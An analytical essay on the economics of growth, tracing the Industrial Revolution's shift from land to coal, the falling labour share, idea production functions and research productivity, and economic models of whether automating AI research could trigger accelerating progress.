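If productivity had already been growing for most of a century by 1688, the Glorious Revolution of that year, which made the Crown share power with Parliament, may have helped to sustain growth but cannot have started it. That is hard to reconcile with Douglass North and Barry Weingast's popular explanation that the revolution laid the foundation for growth by securing property rights. Bouscasse and colleagues think earlier developments are more likely to have started it, including printing, rising literacy, the decline of feudalism and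 the expansion of foreign trade.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, emphasises the growth of useful knowledge. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* summarises his theory, which distinguishes propositional knowledge, about why things work, from prescriptive knowledge, about how to make them. During the eighteenth century, learned societies, encyclopedias and private letters connected people who had one kind of knowledge with people who had the other. James Watt learned from the chemist Joseph Black why his steam engine behaved as it did, and Watt's struggle to save steam drew Black's attention to latent heat. Each side gave the other new problems and new answers, so progress led to further progress. Earlier bursts of invention had faded because they lacked this exchange.

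Mokyr doubts that the Industrial Revolution depended on coal, so the two explanations conflict on that point, but otherwise they are compatible. Coal alone was not enough, because England was already burning a lot of it in 1700, when productivity was growing slowly. Useful knowledge helps explain why people kept improving the steam engine, and coal helps explain why a better engine mattered so much in a country short of land. Robert Allen, another economic historian, adds that high British wages and cheap British coal made it profitable to invent machines that used coal and saved labour.

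### From land to labour

Land was scarce, and nobody could make more of it. New technology used coal to do some of what land had done, so land became less important in production. Adding labour and capital, which people could increase, then raised output much more than before. In the analogy with AI, human labour takes the place of land, and AI takes the place of coal.

The first step is only roughly true. Companies cannot order more workers as they order more computers, and a child takes about two decades to grow into a worker. But labour is less fixed than land, because populations grow, people migrate, and education makes workers more productive. A shortage of land once stopped incomes from growing, but a shortage of workers never has. Modern incomes have risen for two centuries even though every industry needs people.

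The analogy is weakest at the second step. Land had many uses, but a large part of what it supplied was energy, in the form of firewood, animal feed and food for workers, so one cheap substitute could replace much of it. Labour has far more varied uses. People write software, repair roofs, calm frightened patients, negotiate contracts and look after children, and an AI system that does one of these well may be useless for another. As people get richer, they also tend to spend more on services that use a lot of labour, such as health care. The economy could keep depending on people because demand moves towards whatever machines do badly.

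Coal never came close to replacing land completely, but it reduced the economy's dependence on land enough to change how the economy grew. Land's exponent was still 0.29 in 1860, after falling from 0.54 over about a century.

A rough calculation shows how much growth could rise if AI partly relieved the labour constraint. In the standard growth model, output per person eventually grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's exponent. With TFP growth of 1 percent a year and an exponent of 0.5, that is 2 percent a year. If AI halved the exponent, growth would rise to 4 percent. That would be a remarkable and lasting change, but far slower growth than in an economy that doubles every few weeks. The formula gives runaway growth only as the exponent approaches zero, and whether that could happen depends on how far machines can produce more machines without people.

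The analogy may understate the effect of AI in one respect. Coal replaced land as a source of energy, but research still depended on people as much as before. AI might replace labour in research as well as in production.

Mokyr's theory suggests that faster progress in research depends on knowledge flowing both ways between scientists and the people who apply their work. Cpwalker argues that AI makes existing science much easier for engineers and doctors to use, but does less to carry what they learn back to scientists. Toyota engineers provided this kind of feedback in 2020, when they found that solid-state batteries were failing in a way that no theory had predicted. Researchers at Vanderbilt University then revised the theory, which led to better design rules. Such exchanges are uncommon because companies usually keep their failures secret. Cpwalker's argument is persuasive for AI that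 assists people, but less so for AI that does research and runs its own experiments, since it would see the failures itself.

Farming shows that a technology can raise output enormously without loosening this kind of constraint. An acre of crops fed far more people than an acre of wild land. But unlike coal, which reduced the need for land, farming required land for everything it produced, and land became scarce again as the population grew.

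AI could make workers more productive or replace them. An assistant that doubles what each programmer can write is like a better crop, because every program still needs a programmer. A system that writes, tests and maintains programs on its own is more like coal. Both would raise output, but only the second would let output grow without more people.

### What labour's share of income can reveal

Economists learned that land had become less important from what its owners earned. The corresponding measure for workers is the labour share. *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an entry in the Federal Reserve database FRED, defines this as the pay workers in a sector receive divided by the value of the sector's output. If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, this share should fall.

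The labour share in American business outside farming fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, but it is less than one percentage point below the figure a year earlier. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. It was still above 64 percent in 2001, according to Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), so most of the decline came in the decade after 2001, long before AI could write a usable program.

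The likely causes of the long decline in workers' share of income include cheaper computing, globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of a few very profitable companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The fall has been steeper in the past several years, and the article attributes much of that to a boom in corporate profits. Pre-tax profits reached a record 13.2 percent of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026) that the productivity gains so far predate AI.

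The AI boom can also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. As Texas Border Business explains, some of the income that does not go to workers covers the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and computers wear out quickly. A country that buys many AI chips will see that cost rise. The labour share can also fall when the mix of industries changes, as it has in Taiwan, which makes much of the world's AI hardware. udn's *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高*, a Taiwanese news report, gives employees' share of national output as 41.27 percent in 2025, down from 43.03 percent the year before. A government statistician attributed the fall to the growth of electronics, an industry that needs a lot of machinery and relatively few people. Such a shift could lower the labour share even if every factory kept all its staff.

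The labour share of the whole economy is therefore a poor early indicator, and the labour share of the AI supply chain might be a better one. Suppose a customer pays 100 dollars for AI services. The AI company spends 20 dollars on wages and 50 on computing, and keeps 30. If 30 percent of the computing bill ends up as wages at data centres, chip factories and power companies, then workers receive 35 of the 100 dollars.

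This share would help show how much AI still depends on people. If it stays high, the industry can double its output only by finding many more engineers, electricians and builders, and labour will limit AI as it limits everything else. If the share falls towards zero while AI grows into a large part of the economy, the labour constraint is loosening. The industry's size matters because a tiny industry that needs no workers does not free the rest of the economy from needing them.

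The measurement is also practical. It concerns the present, so nobody has to guess what future AI systems will be able to do, and different researchers could study chip design, construction and electricity separately. Economists do not yet seem to have produced an estimate for the whole chain.

However, profits would make the result hard to interpret. When a chip designer has few competitors and charges far more than its chips cost to make, the labour share of the chain falls, even if each chip takes as many hours of work as before. The share would rise again if competitors drove prices down. A useful study would therefore have to measure both wages and hours of work along the chain.

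## What has sustained industrial-era growth, and must it end?

Coal made the economy less dependent on land, but people still did all the research, and research now requires far more of them. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) reports that American spending on research and other intellectual products has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. By most measures, total factor productivity growth has been flat or falling over the same period. Growth can therefore continue at its old pace only if research effort keeps rising steeply or research becomes more productive.

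### The idea production function

Economists describe this relationship with an idea production function, an equation that relates the speed of technological progress to research effort and to the technology already reached. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the consequences of very fast AI-driven progress, uses a common version:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

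A is the level of technology, usually measured as TFP. S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and α is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how much faster research progresses when more people work on it at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller, for example because two teams make the same discovery. With λ = 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast.

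The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. With any β above zero, the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage improvement each year. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still help later ones, so each researcher adds more to technology than before, but these additions grow more slowly than technology itself. When β is above 1, each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

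Growth is steady only when the right-hand side of the equation stays constant, which means that S^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. If research effort grows at a rate g_S, then S^λ grows at λ × g_S. In the same way, if technology grows at a rate g_A, then A^β grows at β × g_A. Setting the two equal gives the steady growth rate:

g_A = λ × g_S / β

The usual values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which assumes λ = 0.75 and estimates β at 2.4 for 1930 to 2015, when research effort grew by a little over 4 percent a year. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, the steady rate is 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. The assumption about λ hardly affects this result. With λ = 1, the estimate of β rises to 3.1 and the steady rate is 1.29 percent.

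These values imply that each time technology doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes about nine times as many researchers. If the number of researchers grows 4 percent a year, it increases ninefold in 56 years, which is also how long technology takes to double at 1.25 percent a year.

The steady growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its level. Suppose a country doubles its number of researchers once, and the number then grows at its old rate. Progress speeds up at first, but better technology makes further progress harder, so growth drifts back to 1.25 percent. The country's technology remains more advanced than it would have been without the extra researchers.

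If research effort stops growing, technology's growth rate falls towards zero. With S constant, A^β rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. Technology's growth rate starts at 1.25 percent, halves after 33 years and drops to about 0.3 percent after a century. Technology still has no upper limit, but each doubling takes several times as long as the last.

With β = 1, a constant number of researchers would produce a straight line like the one Philippon found in American TFP. But research effort grew strongly throughout those decades, so if the equation is right, β must be well above 1.

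### Why research needs more people than it used to

Bloom and colleagues start from the identity that a technology's growth rate equals the number of researchers working on it multiplied by the productivity of each. Researcher productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The paper estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of college-educated men, so an "effective researcher" represents an amount of spending, which may pay for equipment as well as people.

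Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay that disputes their conclusion, describes similar results for farming. Yields of the main American crops grew a steady 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort on them rose sixfold to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

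Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling required only about 15 percent more researchers. For the economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity requires about nine times as many. Progress evidently gets harder at very different rates in different fields, and a single β for the whole economy averages over them.

The simplest explanation for falling research productivity is that people find the easy ideas first. Another is the burden of knowledge, which the economist Benjamin Jones described in 2009. As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before contributing, so training takes longer, people specialise more narrowly, and projects need larger teams. If this is right, plenty of good ideas may be left, but researchers spend more of their short careers learning enough to reach them. Both explanations fit the productivity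 figures equally well, but the burden of knowledge would matter less for an AI researcher that could be copied after training.

Ekerdt and Wu offer a third explanation, that the average ability of researchers has fallen. The share of American workers who do research has tripled since 1960. If the most able people were already in research, those who joined later were on average less able, and a count of researchers overstates how much effort has grown. For example, if a workforce doubles and its average ability falls by a quarter, effective effort rises by only half.

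Ekerdt and Wu estimate this effect from earnings. Researchers who moved to other graduate jobs had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Combining such comparisons with changes in the spread of earnings, they find that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Most of the fall comes from the expansion of college education, since the share of graduates who go into research has declined. The method uses pay as a guide to research ability, so it would be misleading if the labour market rewarded something else.

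In the appendix to a later version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) look for the same pattern in patents. Among inventors in the first ten years of their careers, those who started in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They admit that the burden of knowledge could explain part of this gap, because inventors with more to learn may take longer to become productive.

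If a fall in researchers' average ability explains part of the decline in research productivity, the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen more slowly than Bloom and colleagues thought. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that long-run growth would then be 1.85 times the standard estimate. In a simple model, that raises growth in income per person from roughly 0.6 to 1.1 percent a year. Average ability should also stop falling once the research share of the workforce levels off, but research effort would then lose one of its main sources of growth.

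Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question whether research has become less productive. They compare the research spending of American firms with their patents and find that patents per unit of research input have risen. Patents are still associated with faster growth in a firm's labour productivity, as they were four decades ago. But the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined.

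Asterisk describes an earlier version of these results. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 percent since 1977, though it varied too much to be sure of an increase. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets. More productive firms take customers from less productive ones less often than they used to, so good inventions spread more slowly through the economy.

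The two sets of patent results conflict less than they seem to. Ekerdt and Wu compare newer with older inventors whose patents were granted in the same year, which gives little evidence about whether inventors as a whole are producing more than they did in 1980. Fort and colleagues measure the trend over time but not who is responsible for it.

Asterisk's explanation works well for crops, where a better seed raises average yields only if farmers buy it. It is less convincing for chips, because density is a property of the chip itself and has kept rising on schedule, though it has taken 18 times the effort. Patents are an uncertain measure of ideas, because firms file them for legal and commercial reasons that change over time. The evidence probably supports a mixture of explanations, in which case β = 2.4 measures how hard it has become to raise productivity, including both having ideas and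 getting inventions into use.

What more research could achieve depends on which explanation is right. As EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, if Bloom and colleagues are right, faster growth requires more or better researchers. If markets are the obstacle, many of the extra ideas those researchers produced would have little effect.

### Running out of researchers

Research effort that grows 4 percent a year doubles every 18 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the number of researchers worldwide at roughly ten million, out of 8 billion people. If the population stayed the same and the number of researchers grew 4 percent a year, a tenth of humanity would be doing research in about 110 years, and everyone would be in about 170 years.

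Growth at that pace was possible because both the population and the share of people in research were rising. That share must eventually level off, after which research effort can grow only as fast as the population. The world's population now grows by about 1 percent a year, and that rate is falling. With λ and β as before, 1 percent annual growth in research effort supports technological growth of only 0.3 percent a year.

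On the theory's own terms, then, recent growth was never on a path that could last. The steady-growth formula gives a good account of the twentieth century only because research effort happened to grow at a fairly constant rate, and it did so partly by drawing people out of other work. (Ekerdt and Wu cite earlier papers by Charles Jones and John Fernald that reach this conclusion, describing modern growth as a long transition that merely looks steady.)

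Populations may also start to shrink. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, notes that women in high-income countries have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep a population from shrinking. In a talk the same year, Jones gave the figure as 1.8 in the United States and 1.7 across high-income countries. Most growth models assume a constant or growing population. When the population shrinks in a standard model, living standards stagnate "for a population that vanishes".

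The idea production function makes it easy to see why. This table starts with technology at 1 and growing by 1.25 percent a year, and uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4:

| Research effort | Growth of technology after 100 years | Level of technology after 100 years | Level in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year | 1.25% | 3.5 | No limit |
| Grows 1% a year | 0.5% | 2.0 | No limit |
| Stays constant | 0.3% | 1.8 | No limit, but ever slower |
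| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.2% | 1.6 | Just under 2 |

In the last row, technology never doubles again. Each generation of researchers is smaller than the one before and faces harder problems, and the total they will ever discover is finite. Over the first century, however, technology advances only slightly less with a shrinking research workforce than with a constant one. Most of the slowdown in both cases comes from losing the earlier 4 percent growth.

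Jones adds that a society may want a growing population but adopt policies to achieve it too late, when even the best available policy can leave it on the shrinking path.

How soon any of this would slow growth is much less certain. Birth rates can change, and the share of people in research could rise for decades, particularly in countries where few people have had the chance to become scientists. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, think the theory has a reasonable record. It predicts that output growth will slow as population growth slows, which roughly matches the later twentieth century, and that sustained growth will be of the same order as the fastest population growth, around 3 percent a year. They still give some weight to explanations that treat institutions as more fundamental than the number of researchers. If those are right, an economy with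 a smaller population but better institutions might keep growing.

### Running out of inventions, or of atoms

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon expects slower growth because the century after 1870 brought improvements that can happen only once, a reason that has little to do with the number of researchers. Homes gained electric light, running water and indoor toilets. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet, and has hardly become faster since the late 1950s. The inventions of recent decades have mostly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information, which are a smaller part of life. Gordon also expects an ageing population and the end of rapid gains in schooling to hold back growth.

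Gordon's argument explains well why American productivity grew so fast in the middle of the twentieth century. It is weaker as a forecast, because a list of past inventions cannot show what is left to invent. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo also had sound reasons to expect stagnation, based on the economy they knew. The argument is best read as a reason not to treat the growth of 1920 to 1970 as normal.

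In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky makes a much more general argument that such growth must end, whatever people invent. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

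The obvious objection is that growth doesn't have to use more matter. A better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky answers this in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with a deliberately absurd example. Suppose that the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, that a person could live a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy were a person having that year. Growth of 2 percent would pass even this total in a little over 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150, having counted ten times too many seconds in a year, but at 2 percent growth a factor of ten takes only 116 years.)

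Karnofsky's conclusion is hard to avoid because even an economy a million times larger than he allows would add only about 700 years of 2 percent growth. He concedes that this is not a proof, since people might one day value something to a degree that now seems senseless. But the argument makes another ten thousand years of 2 percent growth very hard to believe in, with or without AI.

The limit set by the supply of atoms is almost no help in predicting the next century. If we knew only that growth must slow at some point in the next 82 centuries, with each equally likely, the chance of it slowing in any particular century would be a little over 1 percent. Karnofsky's *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* answers the complaint that such a distant limit can be ignored by looking at history as an observer billions of years old might. To that observer, a few thousand years is a moment, and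 the present growth rate has only just begun. That is a reason to regard the period as unusual, but predictions for 2050 need evidence on a shorter timescale. The supply of researchers is a much tighter limit than the supply of atoms, since it would stop the present pattern within a century or two.

The limit also does not determine how growth will end. Karnofsky names three possibilities: stagnation, an explosion that quickly runs up against the limits, and a collapse after some catastrophe. An explosion would bring the end much closer, because an economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most about 20 years. Karnofsky thinks gradual stagnation is not the most likely outcome because growth has accelerated over the long run, but he relies on Roodman's curve, and growth has been below that curve since 1960.

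Under the idea production function, growth tends towards stagnation as long as people do the research, because research becomes harder while the supply of new researchers runs out. Growth could accelerate only if something that can multiply much faster than people did the research.

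## How could machine researchers make progress accelerate?

Machine researchers could speed up progress in two ways that are easy to confuse. They could enlarge the research workforce, which would no longer depend on the supply of people. The pace of progress would then rise only while something kept enlarging that workforce. Machine researchers could also improve AI itself, so that each advance adds research effort that helps produce the next one. If this feedback were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating on its own until it reached some limit.

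### A larger research workforce

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many researchers one company's computers could replace. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. On AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens per task. Dividing the daily total by that average gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day, give or take a factor of ten. The world has roughly ten million human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than present systems do.

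*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers how machine researchers would affect technology as a whole. When it was written, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of machine researchers by 25 each year. A much slower, conservative scenario begins when machines contribute as much research effort as people do, and assumes no larger training runs and no feedback. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, 2.5-fold from better algorithms and twofold from more computers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

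They put this increase into the idea production function, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 as before. TFP ends the decade about 50 times higher, which would take more than 300 years at the old rate of 1.25 percent a year. (Calculating in yearly steps reproduces the figure of 50. With continuous growth, the same equation gives about 33, equivalent to 280 years at the old rate, which hardly changes the argument.) Research gets harder so quickly in this equation that ten million times the effort yields fewer than six doublings of technology.

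Making a century of progress in a decade would require roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort. Effort must first rise about 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 to keep up that pace as research gets harder, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. The increase in the conservative scenario is more than ten thousand times as large as the 600-fold total.

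This margin depends on how well research can be divided among more and more researchers. With λ = 0.75, every tenfold increase in effort makes research 5.6 times as fast, however many researchers there already are. In a note that credits the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which extra researchers run out of useful things to do in parallel:

growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

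In this formula, each tenfold increase in effort S adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology instead of multiplying it. The units are set so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as in the first formula. The formula also assumes that research does not get harder as technology advances. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises TFP growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent by the end of the decade. Because growth climbs to that rate gradually, technology rises about 2.9-fold over the ten years, equal to 70 years of progress at today's rate. If research does get harder, with β = 2.4, technology rises only about 1.7-fold, equal to 35 years of progress.

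Depending on the formula, a decade would therefore bring between 35 years and three centuries of progress. History is little help in choosing a formula, because no research workforce has ever grown fivefold a year for a decade. Even the lowest figure is three and a half times the normal pace, so the case for faster progress is much stronger than the case for any particular multiple.

### When better AI supplies more researchers

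Nearly every useful technology contributes a little to its own improvement. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, went on sale in 1959 and saved Xerox's engineers some trips to the library, which presumably brought the next copier slightly sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that this feedback loop died out almost at once. A feedback loop accelerates progress only if each round of improvement helps enough to make the next round quicker, even though the next round is harder.

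The idea production function turns this into a simple condition. Let A now stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that machines do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. Replacing S with A in the function gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

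where c is a constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining problems are harder. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β.

Economists usually write the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call r the returns to research effort. It measures how many times a technology doubles when the cumulative research effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1. The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months:

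| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

In the first column, all later doublings together take less than another two years, so the equation reaches infinity before the end of the eighth year. The last column also includes feedback, and the software still becomes a thousand times better, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The columns would be hard to tell apart during the first two years.

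No real technology stays in the first column forever. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect r to drop below 1 as a technology approaches its physical limits, which makes accelerating growth the early part of an S-shaped curve. It is uncertain how far AI software is from such limits, but MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency, and they think software could eventually become much more efficient than the brain.

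With the values for the whole economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, r is only 0.31. If AI software were like technology in general, fully automating AI research would not cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research sharply accelerate AI progress. The argument therefore requires research effort to yield much more progress in AI software than in most fields. This is possible, since fields differ widely. For computer chip density, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5.

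### What the estimates of r are worth

Chan and colleagues describe four frictions that work against acceleration. Returns to research diminish; experiments need computing power and training needs data; some tasks are hard to automate; and some processes, such as long training runs, take time. An estimate of r accounts for only diminishing returns.

The most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers in three fields and compares its growth with how quickly better software reduced the computing power needed for a given result. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90 percent interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. The other two intervals include values both above and below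 1: 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast an intelligence explosion might be. With average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half, as long as r stays the same and no other bottleneck appears.

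That timing depends on a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is doubtful because researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill regard exponents above 1 as unrealistic and hope only that the ratio of λ to β is sound. If λ were 0.6 and r were the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years and some 20 doublings of software quality, instead of 17 months and eight or nine doublings. Twenty doublings would take software past the efficiency of the human brain. So even with an exact estimate of r, we could tell only whether progress accelerates, not how soon or by how much.

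The data are weak in several other ways. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections" that owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate of improvement for software quality, so they must assume that the rate was constant. Computing power also grew rapidly in the same years, and some software improvements have their full effect only at large scale, so some gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. That would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates exclude improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

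### Computing power and data

AI researchers spend much of their effort on experiments, which use the same scarce chips that machine researchers would run on. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If computing power stayed fixed while the number of researchers grew, only the remaining third of the research input would expand. In the simplest model, this divides every estimate of r by three. Even the highest estimate, 1.9, falls to 0.6, so progress fades.

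The result depends on how well additional thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is above 1, machine researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips by choosing and designing experiments better, and the original estimates of r apply. If it is exactly 1, the division by three is right. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort no matter how many machine researchers there are. Progress would then keep accelerating only if new ideas became easier to find as AI advanced, which few people expect.

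Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. A company facing higher wages and cheaper chips should buy more chips per employee, and the size of its response shows how easily chips and employees can replace each other. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 with one specification and about zero with the other. The first would make an intelligence explosion plausible, and the second would nearly rule it out.

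The two specifications give different results because they define the research input differently. The first uses raw computing power, which became far cheaper relative to wages. Companies responded by spending a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if chips could replace people. The second uses experiments near the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing itself became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if the experiments were essential.

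More efficient software does not remove the limit that computing power places on experiments. It reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but it also lets companies train more powerful models with the same chips, and improving those models takes larger experiments. Machine researchers could get around this limit only by learning more from small experiments. Human researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, and it is unclear how much further that practice can go.

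Neither specification deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption held constant the number of large experiments, one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. When they calculated computing prices another way, the first specification's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the critical value of 1, but the new estimate is too imprecise to exclude 1.

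A ceiling could also be high enough to allow a large acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of brilliant machine researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. In the discussion of that post, he accepts the objection that bottlenecks may be even weaker, because the ratio of researchers to chips has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. The objection is less convincing if the scarce input is large experiments, because their number has changed much less than raw computing power.

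Better chips would relieve the shortage, and machine researchers could help design them. Davidson and colleagues estimate r for chip technology at about 4, and think it is probably still comfortably above 1 after lowering it further to account for approaching physical limits. In their rough judgment, software improvements alone have about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration, and software and chip design together about 75 percent, if people do nothing to slow the process. Chip improvements also take longer to arrive, because someone has to build or refit factories before a new design can be used for research, whereas new software can be used almost immediately.

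The supply of data also limits progress. Chan and colleagues predict that text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have found a partial substitute by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a machine researcher can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. It is less suited to biology, where the checks often involve slow and expensive laboratory work.

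### More researchers or better ones

The models described so far treat better AI as more machine researchers of the same quality. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. This simplification would be harmless if enough mediocre researchers could always replace an excellent one, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that hard to believe. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

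Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks, which adds no research labour. Both must improve fast enough for progress to accelerate, so each has its own version of r, and the lower value determines whether progress accelerates.

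Tadepalli estimates that each year AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The return on efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold. To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. These figures give a return on capability of 3.45.

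Both figures are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and 49 percent of the draws produced an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. Published estimates of efficiency growth vary from about 9 to about 220 percent a year, and measuring it better would resolve more of the uncertainty than measuring all the other inputs better combined.

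The model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, so it cannot be used to decide between Whitfill and Wu's two specifications. It also assumes that people will always do some of the tasks, and it treats AI that surpasses people at a task as merely more efficient. If superhuman judgment about which ideas to pursue contributed more than any number of ordinary researchers, progress could be faster than the model allows.

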